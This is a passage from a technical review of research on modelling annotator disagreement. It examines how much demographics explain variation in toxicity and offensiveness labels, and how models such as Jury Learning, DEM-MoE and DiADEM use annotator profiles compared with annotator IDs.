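| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | Demographics | 2.9% | 4% |
| Irony, annotators in five countries | Demographics | 9.1% | 11% |
| Social acceptability, mostly US crowd workers | Demographics | 9.7% | 15% |
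| Toxicity, data of Kumar and colleagues | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 10.6% | 14% |
| US presidential vote, 2012 | Demographics, attitudes, behaviour | 71.9% | 71.9% |

The correction helps, but the highest value is still about a fifth of the figure for voting. Some of the remaining gap exists because the election survey asked about political attitudes, which strongly predict how someone votes, while most annotation datasets record only basic demographics. The 10.6% for the toxicity data also reflects people's views about toxic content and their online habits, as well as their demographics.

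Hu and Collier also found that these shares limit what a language model can do with the same information. They had models predict how each of 600 survey respondents answered 21 questions, using two sets of metadata for each question. The variance that the models' predictions explained rose roughly linearly with the variance that a linear regression could explain from the metadata. One of the best models they tested, Tulu-2-70b-dpo, explained about 81% as much variance as the regression. When the regression explained less than 10%, however, the models' predictions often explained almost nothing, and most annotation datasets are in that range.

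Mohammadi and colleagues give a similar-looking number for a different task. They analysed 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had marked as sexist or not, and concluded that demographic factors account for 8% of the variance. But their method doesn't measure that. They fitted a logistic regression with demographic variables and random intercepts for tweets, annotators and languages, found that the intercepts explain 92.3% of the variance, and treated the remaining 8% as the demographic share. (In one place they say, more carefully, that it covers "demographic variables and residual error".)

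The variances they report for the intercepts are 33.72 for tweets, 5.54 for annotators and 0.30 for languages. A logistic model also has a fixed residual variance of $\pi^2/3\approx3.29$, which represents the randomness of a yes-or-no answer. Putting these together gives

$$\frac{33.72+5.54+0.30}{33.72+5.54+0.30+3.29}=0.923$$

which is exactly the reported figure. The 8% is therefore the residual and nothing else. The demographic coefficients don't enter the calculation at all, so the true demographic share could be higher or lower. The figures do contain a more useful comparison. Stable differences between annotators (5.54) are larger than the residual (3.29), so people's individual tendencies matter a lot in this task even though the tweet matters most.

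### Why an annotator intercept changes the verdict

Hu and Collier's main model and Pei and Jurgens's regressions have an intercept for each text but not for each annotator. Maurer and colleagues include both. An annotator's intercept is that person's general tendency to rate high or low, much like severity in Kennedy and colleagues' model.

They analysed four datasets on harmful language, with up to 19 annotator characteristics and over 300 text features, such as the number of hateful words. With so many possible effects, some will look important by chance. Their models are Bayesian, so they combine the data with a prior assumption about how large the effects are likely to be. Their horseshoe prior pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero and leaves large, well-supported ones mostly unchanged. An effect "survives" if its 90% credible interval, the range that contains the true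 value with 90% probability according to the model, excludes zero.

No annotator characteristic survived on its own in POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings or in Measuring Hate Speech. Text features accounted for five of the seven surviving effects in POPQUORN and 11 of the 15 in Measuring Hate Speech. The rest were interactions.

This appears to contradict Pei and Jurgens, who found significant effects of race and age in the same POPQUORN ratings. To find out why, Maurer and colleagues reran that regression with non-Bayesian methods, once as originally specified and once with annotator intercepts added. Adding the intercepts barely changed the coefficient for Black annotators, from 0.183 to 0.187, but raised its standard error from 0.045 to 0.160, and no demographic effect remained significant.

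The standard error grows because each person rated about 50 comments. Without annotator intercepts, the regression treats 50 ratings by one strict Black annotator as 50 independent pieces of evidence about Black annotators. They are closer to one piece of evidence, because a strict person will probably rate all 50 comments high. If each annotator gives $m$ ratings, and a share $\rho$ of the remaining variance comes from stable differences between annotators, then ignoring those differences makes the standard error for a group too small by a factor of about

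$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With $m=50$, the observed factor of 3.6 implies that $\rho$ is roughly 0.24. So about a quarter of the disagreement that demographics don't explain comes from some people consistently rating higher than others.

Adding annotators would therefore settle the question much faster than adding ratings per annotator. POPQUORN's offensiveness task has 262 annotators, of whom perhaps a few dozen are Black, and having each person rate more comments would not increase the number of people in the sample.

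The 95% confidence interval for the Black coefficient now runs from about −0.13 to 0.50. The data are therefore compatible with both no difference from Asian annotators and a difference of half a point, so they don't show that race has no effect. Pei and Jurgens's estimate remains the best guess from these data, but their confidence in it was too high. Adding annotator intercepts changes the uncertainty of a coefficient much more than its value, which fits Hu and Collier's remark that their estimates stayed very similar when they tried it.

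The same figures give a rough estimate of how much of the variation in people's strictness demographics explain. According to the table above, demographics explain about 4% of the disagreement about POPQUORN comments. Stable differences between people explain a quarter of the rest, so strictness accounts for about 27% of the disagreement in total, and demographics explain about 15% of that share. This is an overestimate, because Pei and Jurgens's regression has 16 demographic coefficients and 246 annotators, and 16 random attributes would explain about 6.5% of the differences in strictness between that many people by chance.

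Other demographic effects may be more robust. Maurer and colleagues did not repeat the politeness regression, which has about twice as many annotators. If its standard errors also grew by a factor of 3.6, the effects of race and gender would no longer be significant, but those of a college degree and five age groups still would be.

When Mohammadi and colleagues fit a simple regression to the sexism data, with no intercepts for tweets or annotators, all nine demographic coefficients were significant at p < 0.001. In their model with those intercepts, three were still significant at the 5% level: annotators in Africa, Latino annotators and people with only a high school education were less likely to call a tweet sexist. The coefficient for Latino annotators was −0.77, about a third the size of the standard deviation between individual annotators.

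The coefficient for Africa is much larger, at −2.87, but it is misleading by itself because the model also has a coefficient of +1.70 for Black annotators. Both apply to a Black annotator who lives in Africa, and together they come to −1.16. This person's odds of calling a tweet sexist are therefore 0.31 times those of an otherwise similar White European, compared with 0.06 times if only the coefficient for Africa is counted.

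### Interactions that a linear model misses

The small shares above may be underestimates, because Hu and Collier's regression only adds up separate effects. It assumes that gender makes the same difference at every age, and that any attribute makes the same difference on every text. Hu and Collier acknowledge this and call the regression a weak baseline.

The earlier example, in which the gap between two groups reversed from one comment to the other, supports the objection. A regression of this kind would attribute none of the variance in the labels to group membership, but if the groups are the same size, membership explains 12% of the variance on each comment.

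In real data, the effect of an annotator's demographics or beliefs can depend on the text or on the annotator's other traits. In POPQUORN, Maurer and colleagues found that hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. In Measuring Hate Speech, the effect of age depended on politics: older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. Race and politics can also change how people rank kinds of text. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), only White or liberal annotators found tweets in African-American English significantly more racist than vulgar tweets.

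Interactions are easy to find by accident because there are so many possible ones. The POPQUORN model alone has 455 candidate effects, more than it has annotators. In Measuring Hate Speech, one of the surviving interactions was between being Hindu and the number of slang words, misspellings and other non-standard tokens in a comment. Maurer and colleagues attribute it to coincidence, since comments with many such tokens happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful.

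D3CODE allows a better test because it has enough annotators to split in two. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided them into halves with similar demographics and fitted the same model to each. Roughly half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves. The only annotator characteristic that survived by itself in both was the importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable, a moral value called care.

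So a linear regression probably understates what demographics can explain. It's hard to know by how much, because Maurer and colleagues report which interactions survive but not what share of the variance they explain. An interaction that holds in only one half of a dataset would also help little in predicting new annotators' labels.

### How self-inconsistency limits prediction

The other objection is that nobody could explain all of the variance, because people don't always agree with themselves. If someone calls a comment toxic on Monday and harmless on Friday, no fixed attribute can account for both answers. Maurer and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis and cite Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) on how stable people's hate speech labels are over time.

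The figure that Xu and Jurgens cite, that annotators contradict their own earlier answers about 25% of the time, gives a sense of how low the ceiling might be. Suppose that each annotator has a usual answer to each item and gives it with probability $p$, independently each time. Two answers by the same person then differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. Setting this to 0.25 gives $p\approx0.85$. A model that knew everybody's usual answer to everything would therefore get 85% of individual labels right. If the two labels are equally common, it would explain

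$$1-\frac{p(1-p)}{0.25}=1-\frac{0.125}{0.25}=50\%$$

of the variance. A raw share of explained variance thus makes any predictor look worse than it is.

Even after this correction, demographics explain only a small share of the disagreement. If half of the disagreement about POPQUORN comments were inconsistency of this kind, demographics would explain 8% of the other half, compared with 4% of the total. They could explain most of the stable disagreement only if nearly all disagreement were inconsistency. The annotator intercepts rule that out, since lasting differences in strictness alone account for about a quarter of the disagreement in POPQUORN.

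Martinez's study of anti-immigrant tweets addresses the problem more directly. Participants rated the same tweets in three separate blocks, and Martinez kept only the 306 of 368 people whose ratings were reliable across blocks. Dolan reports that these participants still disagreed as much within each racial category as they did overall. Much of the disagreement was about which tweets were more racist than others, so two people could have the same average rating but rank the tweets differently. An annotator intercept would not capture this either, because it represents only how high or low a person rates in general.

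## How trained models use annotator metadata

To predict individual labels, a model must be able to predict different labels for the same text depending on the annotator. Designs differ in what information about the annotator the model receives and where this information enters. Dev, the younger rater who found the comment about kids with hoodies "not toxic", will be the example for each design. Suppose he is a 30-year-old White man with a college degree who has also rated other comments.

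### A separate output for each annotator

The multi-annotator model in *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) is a useful reference point because it uses no metadata. A shared text encoder, BERT-base, turns each comment into 768 numbers. Each annotator has an output head, a small layer that converts those numbers into the probability that this person would label the comment toxic. Each head learns only from its own annotator's labels, while everyone's labels train the encoder. The model predicts the majority label by taking a vote among all the heads.

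On 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, labelled for hate speech by 18 people, this model reached an F1 of 59.5 on majority labels, against 57.3 for the same encoder trained directly on those labels. On individual labels, the multi-annotator model scored 63.2, against 60.9 for 18 entirely separate models, so sharing the encoder helped. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues give no individual-label score for a model that ignores who is labelling, so they don't show how much the heads themselves help on that task.

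The design doesn't depend on any of the five claims about groups, but it does need each annotator to be fairly consistent and to label a lot. The Gab annotators averaged about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, on emotions in Reddit posts, 29 of the 82 annotators had fewer than 1,000 training labels, and the model beat the majority-label baseline on only two of six emotions. Without those 29 annotators, it beat the baseline on four, though the ranges of scores still mostly overlapped. In the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, where people typically rated 20 comments, the model would have to learn roughly 1,500 weights for Dev's head from 20 labels, and a new annotator would have no head.

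### Jury Learning

A model can represent Dev with fewer resources by using an embedding, a short list of numbers that it learns for him and feeds into a network shared by all annotators. Xu and Jurgens note that, unlike separate heads, embeddings scale to thousands of annotators with few labels each.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combines embeddings of the comment, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. Everyone in a group contributes to its embedding, so the annotator's own embedding only has to capture how they differ from their groups. The network joins the embeddings and passes them through layers that multiply them with one another, so being under 35 can affect the predicted rating for some comments and not for others. It then predicts the annotator's rating from 0 to 4. Gordon and colleagues borrowed this architecture from recommender systems,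 which similarly predict who will like which film.

The user then chooses a jury, such as six women and six men. The system fills the seats with random annotators from the dataset who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the 12. It repeats this with many juries $J_1, J_2, \dots$ and returns the median of the averages:

$$\hat y(x)=\underset{n}{\operatorname{median}}\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{a\in J_n}\hat y_a(x)\right)$$

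Dev might fill one of the men's seats on the jury, but he would bring his own predicted rating, not an average man's. Group membership therefore serves both as an input to the prediction and as a way to choose jurors. Choosing jurors by group would still work even if group membership didn't make the predictions more accurate. To be useful as an input, it only has to improve predictions for people already in the dataset, because all the jurors come from there.

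Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for Kumar and colleagues' toxicity data. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White jurors implied by the dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The model predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a classifier trained on aggregated ratings.

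That classifier gives everyone the same answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of knowing Dev's demographic groups from the benefit of knowing who Dev is. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) quotes two figures that partly separate them. Jury Learning has an error of 0.81 with the text and demographics, and 0.61 when it also has annotator IDs. Adding the IDs therefore reduces the error by about a quarter. Testing whether demographics contribute anything of their own would require adding them to a model that already has annotator IDs.

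### Describing the annotator in words

Fleisig and colleagues worry that a user who picks a jury may not know whom a comment targets. Their model, trained on the same toxicity data, is designed to identify the target automatically.

The first of its two modules uses RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to predict Dev's rating from text. The text starts with a few sentences about his survey answers, such as which sites he uses and whether he thinks toxic comments are a problem. It then describes him as a White male aged 25 to 34 with a bachelor's degree, and ends with the comment. Fleisig and colleagues describe him in words so that the model can draw on whatever it learned about such people in pretraining.

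The second module, based on GPT-2, lists the groups that a comment targets. If it returns "Black people" for the hoodie comment, the system averages the predicted ratings of the Black annotators who rated that comment, which leaves out Dev's. On 100 comments that the researchers labelled by hand, the module's list was exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%.

The table gives the average error of the first module on individual ratings.

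| Information besides the comment | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.88 |
| Annotator ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

For the average rating among members of the targeted group, the full system reduced the error from 0.76 to 0.59.

The results here, in which an ID seems useless and a description very helpful, are not a fair comparison of the two. The ID was an arbitrary label placed in front of the text, and Fleisig and colleagues suspect that a language model makes poor use of such labels. Jury Learning, which learns an embedding for each ID, gained a lot from the same kind of information.

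The descriptions can also work as IDs, as the lenient woman's profile did in the earlier example. The dataset had no annotator IDs, so Fleisig and colleagues assigned one to each distinct set of answers, and fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one person. If they split the comments at random, about 18 of a typical person's 20 comments were in the training set. The fall from 0.88 to 0.69 is therefore good evidence that the descriptions improve predictions for annotators in the data, but weak evidence that they would do so for new annotators.

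With only gender, education or political leaning as input, the error was 1.0, compared with 0.88 for race alone or for no information about the annotator. Adding a useless input shouldn't raise the error that much, so something else probably varied between training runs. Fleisig later remarked that race helped to predict disagreement while gender and education did not. That remark may rest on these figures, in which case race looks helpful mainly because the other attributes did so badly.

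Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, also aim to give more weight to people with a stake in the content. They use group membership alone, which they consider more practical and less invasive than collecting details about each individual.

### Predicting the disagreement itself

In *Everyone’s Voice Matters*, Wan, Kim and Kang predict how much raters will disagree about a comment, rather than how each rater will label it. They define disagreement as the share of raters who differ from the majority. Five of the eight raters called the hoodie comment toxic, so its disagreement is $1-5/8=0.375$.

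Their model, also based on RoBERTa, receives either the comment alone, the comment with the demographics of all its raters, or the comment with those of a single rater. In the single-rater version, the hoodie comment becomes eight training examples, one with Dev's profile and seven with the others', and the correct answer for each is 0.375.

Wan and colleagues tested this on posts that three people had rated for offensiveness and on statements of social norms that five people had rated for how widely others would agree.

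| Input | Offensiveness: F1 | Offensiveness: squared error | Social norms: F1 | Social norms: squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66.0 | 0.086 | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and all raters' profiles | 65.4 | 0.086 | 14.6 | 0.065 |
| Text and one rater's profile | 85.6 | 0.033 | 48.8 | 0.009 |

Wan and colleagues conclude that demographics help to predict disagreement. But the profiles of all the raters contain more information about the group than one profile does. If demographics explained the improvement, the model given all the profiles (second row) should do at least as well as the model given one (third row), yet it does no better than the model given only the text.

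The repetition of each text seems a more likely cause. It gives the model three or five times as many training examples, which Wan and colleagues suggest may act as oversampling. If copies of one text ended up in both the training and test sets, the model could also have memorized the answer. Wan and colleagues do not compare the model with one trained on repeated texts without profiles, which would have tested this explanation, or with one trained on repeated texts with annotator IDs, which would have shown whether demographics in particular matter.

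Researchers also use the model to estimate whether a disagreement comes from the text or from who happened to rate it. They pair each text with 140 invented profiles and measure how much the predictions vary. Little variation suggests that the level of disagreement comes from the text itself, while a lot suggests that different raters would have disagreed more or less. This use requires only that groups differ on some texts, which is the weakest of the five claims. But the variation measures how the model responds to the words in a profile, so it is informative about people only if the model has learned real differences between them.

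### Letting the profile choose the words

In the designs so far, the annotator's profile joins the text as one more input. Tahaei and Bergler (2025), in *Demographic Features for Annotation-Aware Classification*, use it to decide which words of the text matter. Their Annotation-Wise Attention Network (AWAN) encodes Dev as three numbers, for his gender, age group and ethnicity. A linear layer turns these into a query $\mathbf{q}_a$. The model compares the query with a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ for each word $t$ and uses the results to weight the words' embeddings $\mathbf{h}_t$:

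$$\mathbf{z}_a=\sum_t u_{a,t}\,\mathbf{h}_t,\qquad u_{a,t}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_a\cdot\mathbf{k}_t)}{\sum_s\exp(\mathbf{q}_a\cdot\mathbf{k}_s)}$$

For Dev's profile, the word "kids" might get the most weight, and for someone else's, "criminals". A classifier then predicts the label from $\mathbf{z}_a$.

AWAN has no other information about Dev, so everyone with his profile gets the same prediction. The numerical codes are also a limitation. Ethnicity is coded as one of eight numbers in an arbitrary order, but because the layer is linear, the query for group 4 always lies halfway between the queries for groups 3 and 5.

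Tahaei and Bergler tested AWAN on the sexism data that Mohammadi and colleagues analysed, in which six people labelled each tweet. AWAN predicted the majority label with a macro F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.80 for a model trained on majority labels without demographics. The improvement was largest, from 0.58 to 0.65, on tweets where two of the six people dissented.

Unlike that baseline, though, AWAN learns from individual labels as well as demographics. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gained about two points on the Gab posts from individual labels alone, so a better comparison is with a model that has six output heads and no demographics. On individual labels, this model scored 0.75, while AWAN scored 0.74 or 0.75 depending on the arrangement of the profiles. Tahaei and Bergler accept that the improvement comes from learning from several labels "rather than the demographics alone", but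 they conclude that demographics can help when a model uses them jointly.

The comparison model's six heads correspond to a tweet's six labels, not to particular people, so it has no information about who the annotators are either. AWAN still failed to beat it, so AWAN's scores don't show that demographics improve prediction, let alone that any improvement would transfer.

### Routing annotators to experts

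*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* describes a larger model, DEM-MoE, which uses different parts of its network for different annotators. These parts, called experts, are small networks that can each learn a different way of judging.

The model first joins the embeddings of the hoodie comment, of Dev and of his demographics into one vector $\mathbf{x}$. A gate gives every expert $f_j$ a weight $p_j$, keeps the two or three experts with the highest weights and combines their outputs:

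$$\mathbf{p}=\mathrm{softmax}(W\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \mathbf{h}=\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}p_j\,f_j(\mathbf{x})$$

A final layer turns $\mathbf{h}$ into Dev's predicted rating. Extra terms in the training loss encourage the experts to specialise, without anyone assigning them to groups in advance. On politeness, for example, one expert specialised in women and in people without a high school diploma.

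The design is based on the cohesion claim that members of a group may share ways of judging, but the model does not need this to be true for annotators it has seen. Dev's embedding is part of $\mathbf{x}$, so the gate can choose experts for him individually. New annotators all get the same default embedding, so the model can distinguish them only by demographics, and its usefulness for them depends on transfer.

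The paper compares DEM-MoE with five other models on five datasets and charts the average error for each demographic attribute, but does not give the exact values. DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every attribute on the toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues, for all but race on POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, and for all but gender on a new dataset about how doctors speak to patients. It did less well on politeness. On DICES-350, where demographics predicted ratings least, a Llama model given the annotator's attributes as text did best. DEM-MoE routed almost all annotators in that dataset to two of its experts.

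Unlike the studies by Wan and colleagues and by Tahaei and Bergler, this one includes comparison models that distinguish between annotators without using their demographics. The stronger one, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns embeddings from the text and each annotator's labels. DEM-MoE outperformed it on most attributes in three datasets. But the two models also differ in architecture and training loss, so demographics may not explain the result. Comparing DEM-MoE with a version given shuffled demographics would better isolate their effect.

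This test is important because few annotators in the data share a profile. The last column below shows the average number of annotators per distinct profile, calculated from the paper's counts.

| Dataset | Annotators | Distinct profiles | Annotators per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor–patient conversations | 589 | 478 | 1.2 |
| POPQUORN, offensiveness | 262 | 177 | 1.5 |
| POPQUORN, politeness | 506 | 293 | 1.7 |
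| DICES-350, safety | 123 | 48 | 2.6 |
| Toxicity data of Kumar and colleagues | 17,172 | 2,523 | 6.8 |

The test sets contain new texts, but in the first four datasets the overlap in annotators between training and test sets is 85% to 92%. On the doctor–patient data, a demographic embedding could therefore work almost entirely as a second annotator embedding. DEM-MoE did best on the toxicity data, where this is less of a concern because there are more people per profile and the overlap is 40%.

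The same paper tries to fill gaps in demographic coverage with synthetic labels from a language model told to take on a profile. The best of four models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, had an error of 0.78 on offensiveness, slightly lower than the 0.82 from predicting the dataset's average every time. On politeness and the doctor–patient data, it did worse than predicting the average. Adding synthetic labels to DEM-MoE's training data helped most on offensiveness and safety, and labels from randomly chosen profiles helped more than labels from profiles selected for diversity. If the synthetic labels had helped by supplying missing points of view, one would expect the diverse profiles to help more.

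### Learning how much each attribute matters

Sawkar, Shetty and colleagues (2025) found in *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* that combining demographic attributes improved predictions across four tasks, but that a single attribute sometimes did best. Four of the same researchers later built DiADEM, which *Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2026) describes as learning how much each attribute matters.

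DiADEM uses a separate transformation to turn each of Dev's attributes into a vector, and a learned weight controls how strongly that attribute counts. If gender doesn't help with prediction, its weight can shrink towards zero. The model then combines the descriptions of Dev and the comment by placing them side by side and by multiplying them element by element. The multiplication lets a feature of the comment matter more for some annotators than for others.

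The training loss also penalises the model for getting the amount of disagreement wrong. With five "toxic" labels and three "not toxic" ones, the variance for the hoodie comment is $5/8\times3/8\approx0.23$. If the model predicts "toxic" for all eight raters, its predictions have a variance of zero. The penalty pushes the model to predict which raters would dissent.

Shetty and colleagues report that DiADEM substantially outperforms prompted language models and other neural models on DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offence. Its accuracy on individual labels is 73.4% on DICES and 76.5% on VOICED, according to a benchmark listing. On DICES, its predicted disagreement correlates with the real disagreement at 0.75. Some of this strong correlation could come from the text, since a model may be able to identify a contentious conversation without any information about the raters.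 Comparing DiADEM with a version that uses annotator IDs instead of demographics would show how much the demographics contribute.

The contrastive model in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) also learns how to represent annotators' profiles. During training, it moves the profile representations of people who label alike closer together.

DiADEM's learned weights are largest for race and age on both datasets. In the DEM-MoE paper's regression on DICES-350, race also has by far the largest coefficient (0.56), but age (0.12) is barely ahead of gender (0.11). A weight in DiADEM measures how much the model relies on an attribute, not how much the attribute influences people's judgement. DICES-350 has fewer than three raters per profile, so a model can rely on race and age partly because they help identify individual raters.

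## Tests that separate group membership from individual identity

When demographic attributes improve a model's predictions, the model may have learned how groups label, or may have used the attributes to identify individual annotators. Two experiments by Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues help to distinguish these explanations. The 2023 experiment adds groups to a model that already learns each annotator separately. The 2025 experiment gives a language model attributes, annotator IDs or both, and also tests it on people whose labels were not in its training data.

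### Real groups and shuffled groups

The 2023 experiment builds on the multi-annotator model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, in which annotators share a text encoder but each have their own output head. Orlikowski and colleagues insert a group-specific layer between the encoder and the heads. In the model that groups annotators by age, the encoder's 768 numbers for the hoodie comment pass through the layer for people aged 25 to 34 and then through Dev's own head. Separate models group annotators by gender, education or sexual orientation, and no model uses more than one of these four attributes.

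As described, the group layer and the head are both linear, so together they can't compute anything that the head couldn't compute alone, and any benefit has to come from sharing the group layer across annotators. Each head has 1,538 parameters and learns from about 17 labels, while the layer for women has 590,592 parameters and learns from the labels of 2,450 people. If women have some labelling habit in common, the model can learn it from all their labels together instead of separately for each woman.

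The data are 111,780 toxicity labels that 5,002 annotators gave to 22,360 comments, sampled from the dataset of Kumar and colleagues. Ratings of "moderately toxic" or higher count as toxic. Orlikowski and colleagues compare three models:

- one without group layers
- one with a layer for each real group
- one with the same layers but shuffled groups, which keep their sizes while their members change at random

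They train each model 12 times, test it on unseen comments and calculate macro F1 separately for each group. The table gives the average F1 and standard deviation for some of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Group | Annotators | No groups | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,116 | 68.00 ± 0.49 | 67.66 ± 0.46 | 67.63 ± 0.53 |
| Women | 2,450 | 62.23 ± 0.53 | 62.25 ± 1.19 | 62.41 ± 0.92 |
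| Non-binary people | 23 | 56.33 ± 6.00 | 56.80 ± 7.24 | 58.00 ± 7.49 |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 489 | 59.39 ± 1.58 | 60.44 ± 1.05 | 60.52 ± 1.37 |
| Aged 65 or older | 119 | 63.34 ± 2.07 | 64.70 ± 2.21 | 62.77 ± 2.39 |
| Some college, no degree | 861 | 58.65 ± 1.19 | 59.40 ± 1.79 | 59.99 ± 2.19 |
| Master's degree | 642 | 69.71 ± 0.86 | 69.58 ± 0.93 | 69.45 ± 0.96 |

Always answering "toxic" would score about 41 for men and 42 for women, so all three models learn a lot, but they don't seem to learn it from the groups. Orlikowski and colleagues report no statistically significant differences between the models. Their separate tests on each of the 12 runs do find a few, but after correction for multiple testing, no group had a significant difference in more than two runs.

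For annotators aged 18 to 24, adding real age groups raises the score by about one point, but adding shuffled groups raises it slightly more. The improvement must therefore come from having the extra layer, not from anything the layer learned about young people. Extra parameters can change how well a model trains, and even a random group lets the model share information between annotators who have few labels. Without the shuffled control, the improvement would have looked like modest evidence that age helps. The same pattern appears for people with some college but no degree.

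(When the groups are genders, the shuffle puts about 43% of annotators back where they started, because there are two large groups. This doesn't spoil the control. Every shuffled group has roughly the same mix of men and women, so belonging to one carries no information.)

The null result is more conclusive for large groups than for small ones. Scores for men and women vary by only about a point between runs, so a gain of three points would have been obvious. Non-binary annotators gave only about 115 of the labels in each test set, so their scores are noisy enough that a gain of several points could easily go undetected.

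Orlikowski and colleagues also list broader limits. They tested attributes one at a time, although being a man may mean something different depending on education. They used one dataset, with American annotators and a broad notion of toxicity. They expect groups to matter more for comments about those groups. Their encoder, RoBERTa, is small, with 125 million parameters.

The experiment is also fairly narrow. All three models have a head for each annotator, so it tests only whether groups add anything to what a model has learned about individuals. It can't show whether attributes would help a model that has learned nothing about individuals, or help with new annotators, who have no head. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* uses the same toxicity data, split by text, and reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the separate heads caused the null result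 because each has so few labels to learn from.

### Attributes, IDs or both

The 2025 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues removes several of these limits. It uses Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and gives it four attributes at once. The data are the five tasks in DEMO, with 2,614 annotators and 147,297 labels according to the preprint (147,648 in the published version). Like a reward model, the model has a prediction head that outputs a rating instead of text. The researchers fine-tune it on four kinds of input, shown here as they might look for Dev.

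| Input | What the model reads before the text |
|---|---|
| Text only | Nothing |
| Text and attributes | "white, 30 to 34 years old, a man, a college degree" |
| Text and ID | "unique identifier 72" |
| Text, ID and attributes | Both of the above |

They train each version 30 times with different random seeds and compare average macro F1 on individual labels. The first set of tests uses new texts, but every annotator in the test set also appears in training. About 70% of the texts are used for training and 20% for testing.

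Giving the model annotators' attributes along with the text improved its predictions in all five tasks. Giving it annotator IDs instead improved them far more, and adding attributes to the IDs made no substantial difference. The IDs evidently already provided whatever the model gained from the attributes. A smaller test with another model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern for intimacy and offensiveness.

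IDs worked well here, but Fleisig and colleagues, who also put an ID into the text, found it useless. Llama 3 is much larger than their RoBERTa and may be better at connecting an arbitrary number with a person's habits. It also had more training labels per annotator, with about 29 to 35 in four of the DEMO tasks and 244 in the safety task, compared with about 18 in Fleisig and colleagues' toxicity data.

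The safety result may overstate the value of IDs, though. Orlikowski and colleagues say these data cover the 104 raters who passed quality checks, but their listed training and test sets contain all 123, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had dropped for poor work. A careless rater who always gives the same label is very easy to predict from an ID, so part of the gain on this task could come from recognising such raters.

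IDs also helped the model predict how much people disagree. Orlikowski and colleagues compare the predicted and actual ratings of each text using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps on the scale that ratings would have to move to make the two distributions match. If five people rate an email 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 and the model predicts 3 for everyone, the distance is $(2+2+0+2+2)/5=1.6$.

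A model given only the text must predict the same rating for everyone, so it can't reproduce a split like this. On texts with more disagreement, adding attributes reduced the distance, and adding IDs reduced it further. The input mattered much less on texts where people mostly agreed. With IDs, the model did almost as well on contested texts as on uncontested ones in every task except offensiveness.

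### Predicting people the model has not seen

Orlikowski and colleagues then repeated the comparison on an annotator-disjoint split. For offensiveness, for example, they trained the model on labels from 183 people, chose settings using 26 others, and tested it on another 53. The same texts can appear in training and testing, so the text-only model may already have learned how other people rated a comment. The split therefore tests whether a profile helps predict how a new person's rating will differ from theirs.

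For new annotators, adding attributes, IDs or both to the text produced negligible gains. An ID carries no information about someone the model hasn't seen, so it is a useful baseline, and attributes did not do noticeably better.

This is good evidence against a large benefit for new annotators, but weaker evidence against a small one. The test set for safety has only 25 people, and those for intimacy and offensiveness have 53 each. The reported confidence intervals cover only the variation between the 30 training runs. They leave out the variation from which people were in the test set, which could matter more with so few people.

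One should expect only a small benefit, because demographics explain about 4% of the disagreement in the offensiveness task, by the earlier calculation from Hu and Collier's figures. In the published version of their paper, Orlikowski and colleagues similarly suggest that their results may reflect how weakly demographics affect labels in general, rather than an inability of language models to learn the connection.

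### How a profile becomes an ID

Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that attributes helped the model predict labels from familiar people, but much less from new ones, because it was using each profile as an ID. In the earlier example, a model could learn the lenient woman's habits from her profile because nobody else in the data shared it.

Four ordinary attributes are enough to single someone out. The table starts with 320 annotators and shows the expected number remaining after filtering by each attribute in turn, using invented shares for each attribute and assuming no correlation between them.

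| | A White woman in her fifties with a college degree | An Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 320 | 320 |
| Gender | 160 (50% are women) | 160 (50% are men) |
| Race | 120 (75% are White) | 8 (5% are Asian) |
| Age | 24 (20% are in their fifties) | 1 (12.5% are 40 to 44) |
| Education | 12 (50% have a college degree) | 0.2 (20% have a graduate degree) |

The woman shares her profile with about 11 others. The expected number of people with the man's profile is only 0.2, so most datasets of this size would have nobody like him. But suppose he is there. Each of the other 319 people has a probability of $0.5\times0.05\times0.125\times0.2=0.000625$ of matching him, so the chance that none of them does is

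$$(1-0.000625)^{319}\approx0.82$$

No single attribute identifies him, since there are 160 men and 8 Asian men. All four together very probably do.

The real data look much like this. Among the 262 annotators in the offensiveness task, 17 are White women in their fifties with a college degree, and one is an Asian man aged 40 to 44 with a graduate degree. Annotators in this task average about 35 labels each in the training set, so the man's profile would appear about 35 times, always with his own ratings. The women's profile would appear about 600 times with ratings from 17 different people, so the model could learn only what the women's ratings have in common.

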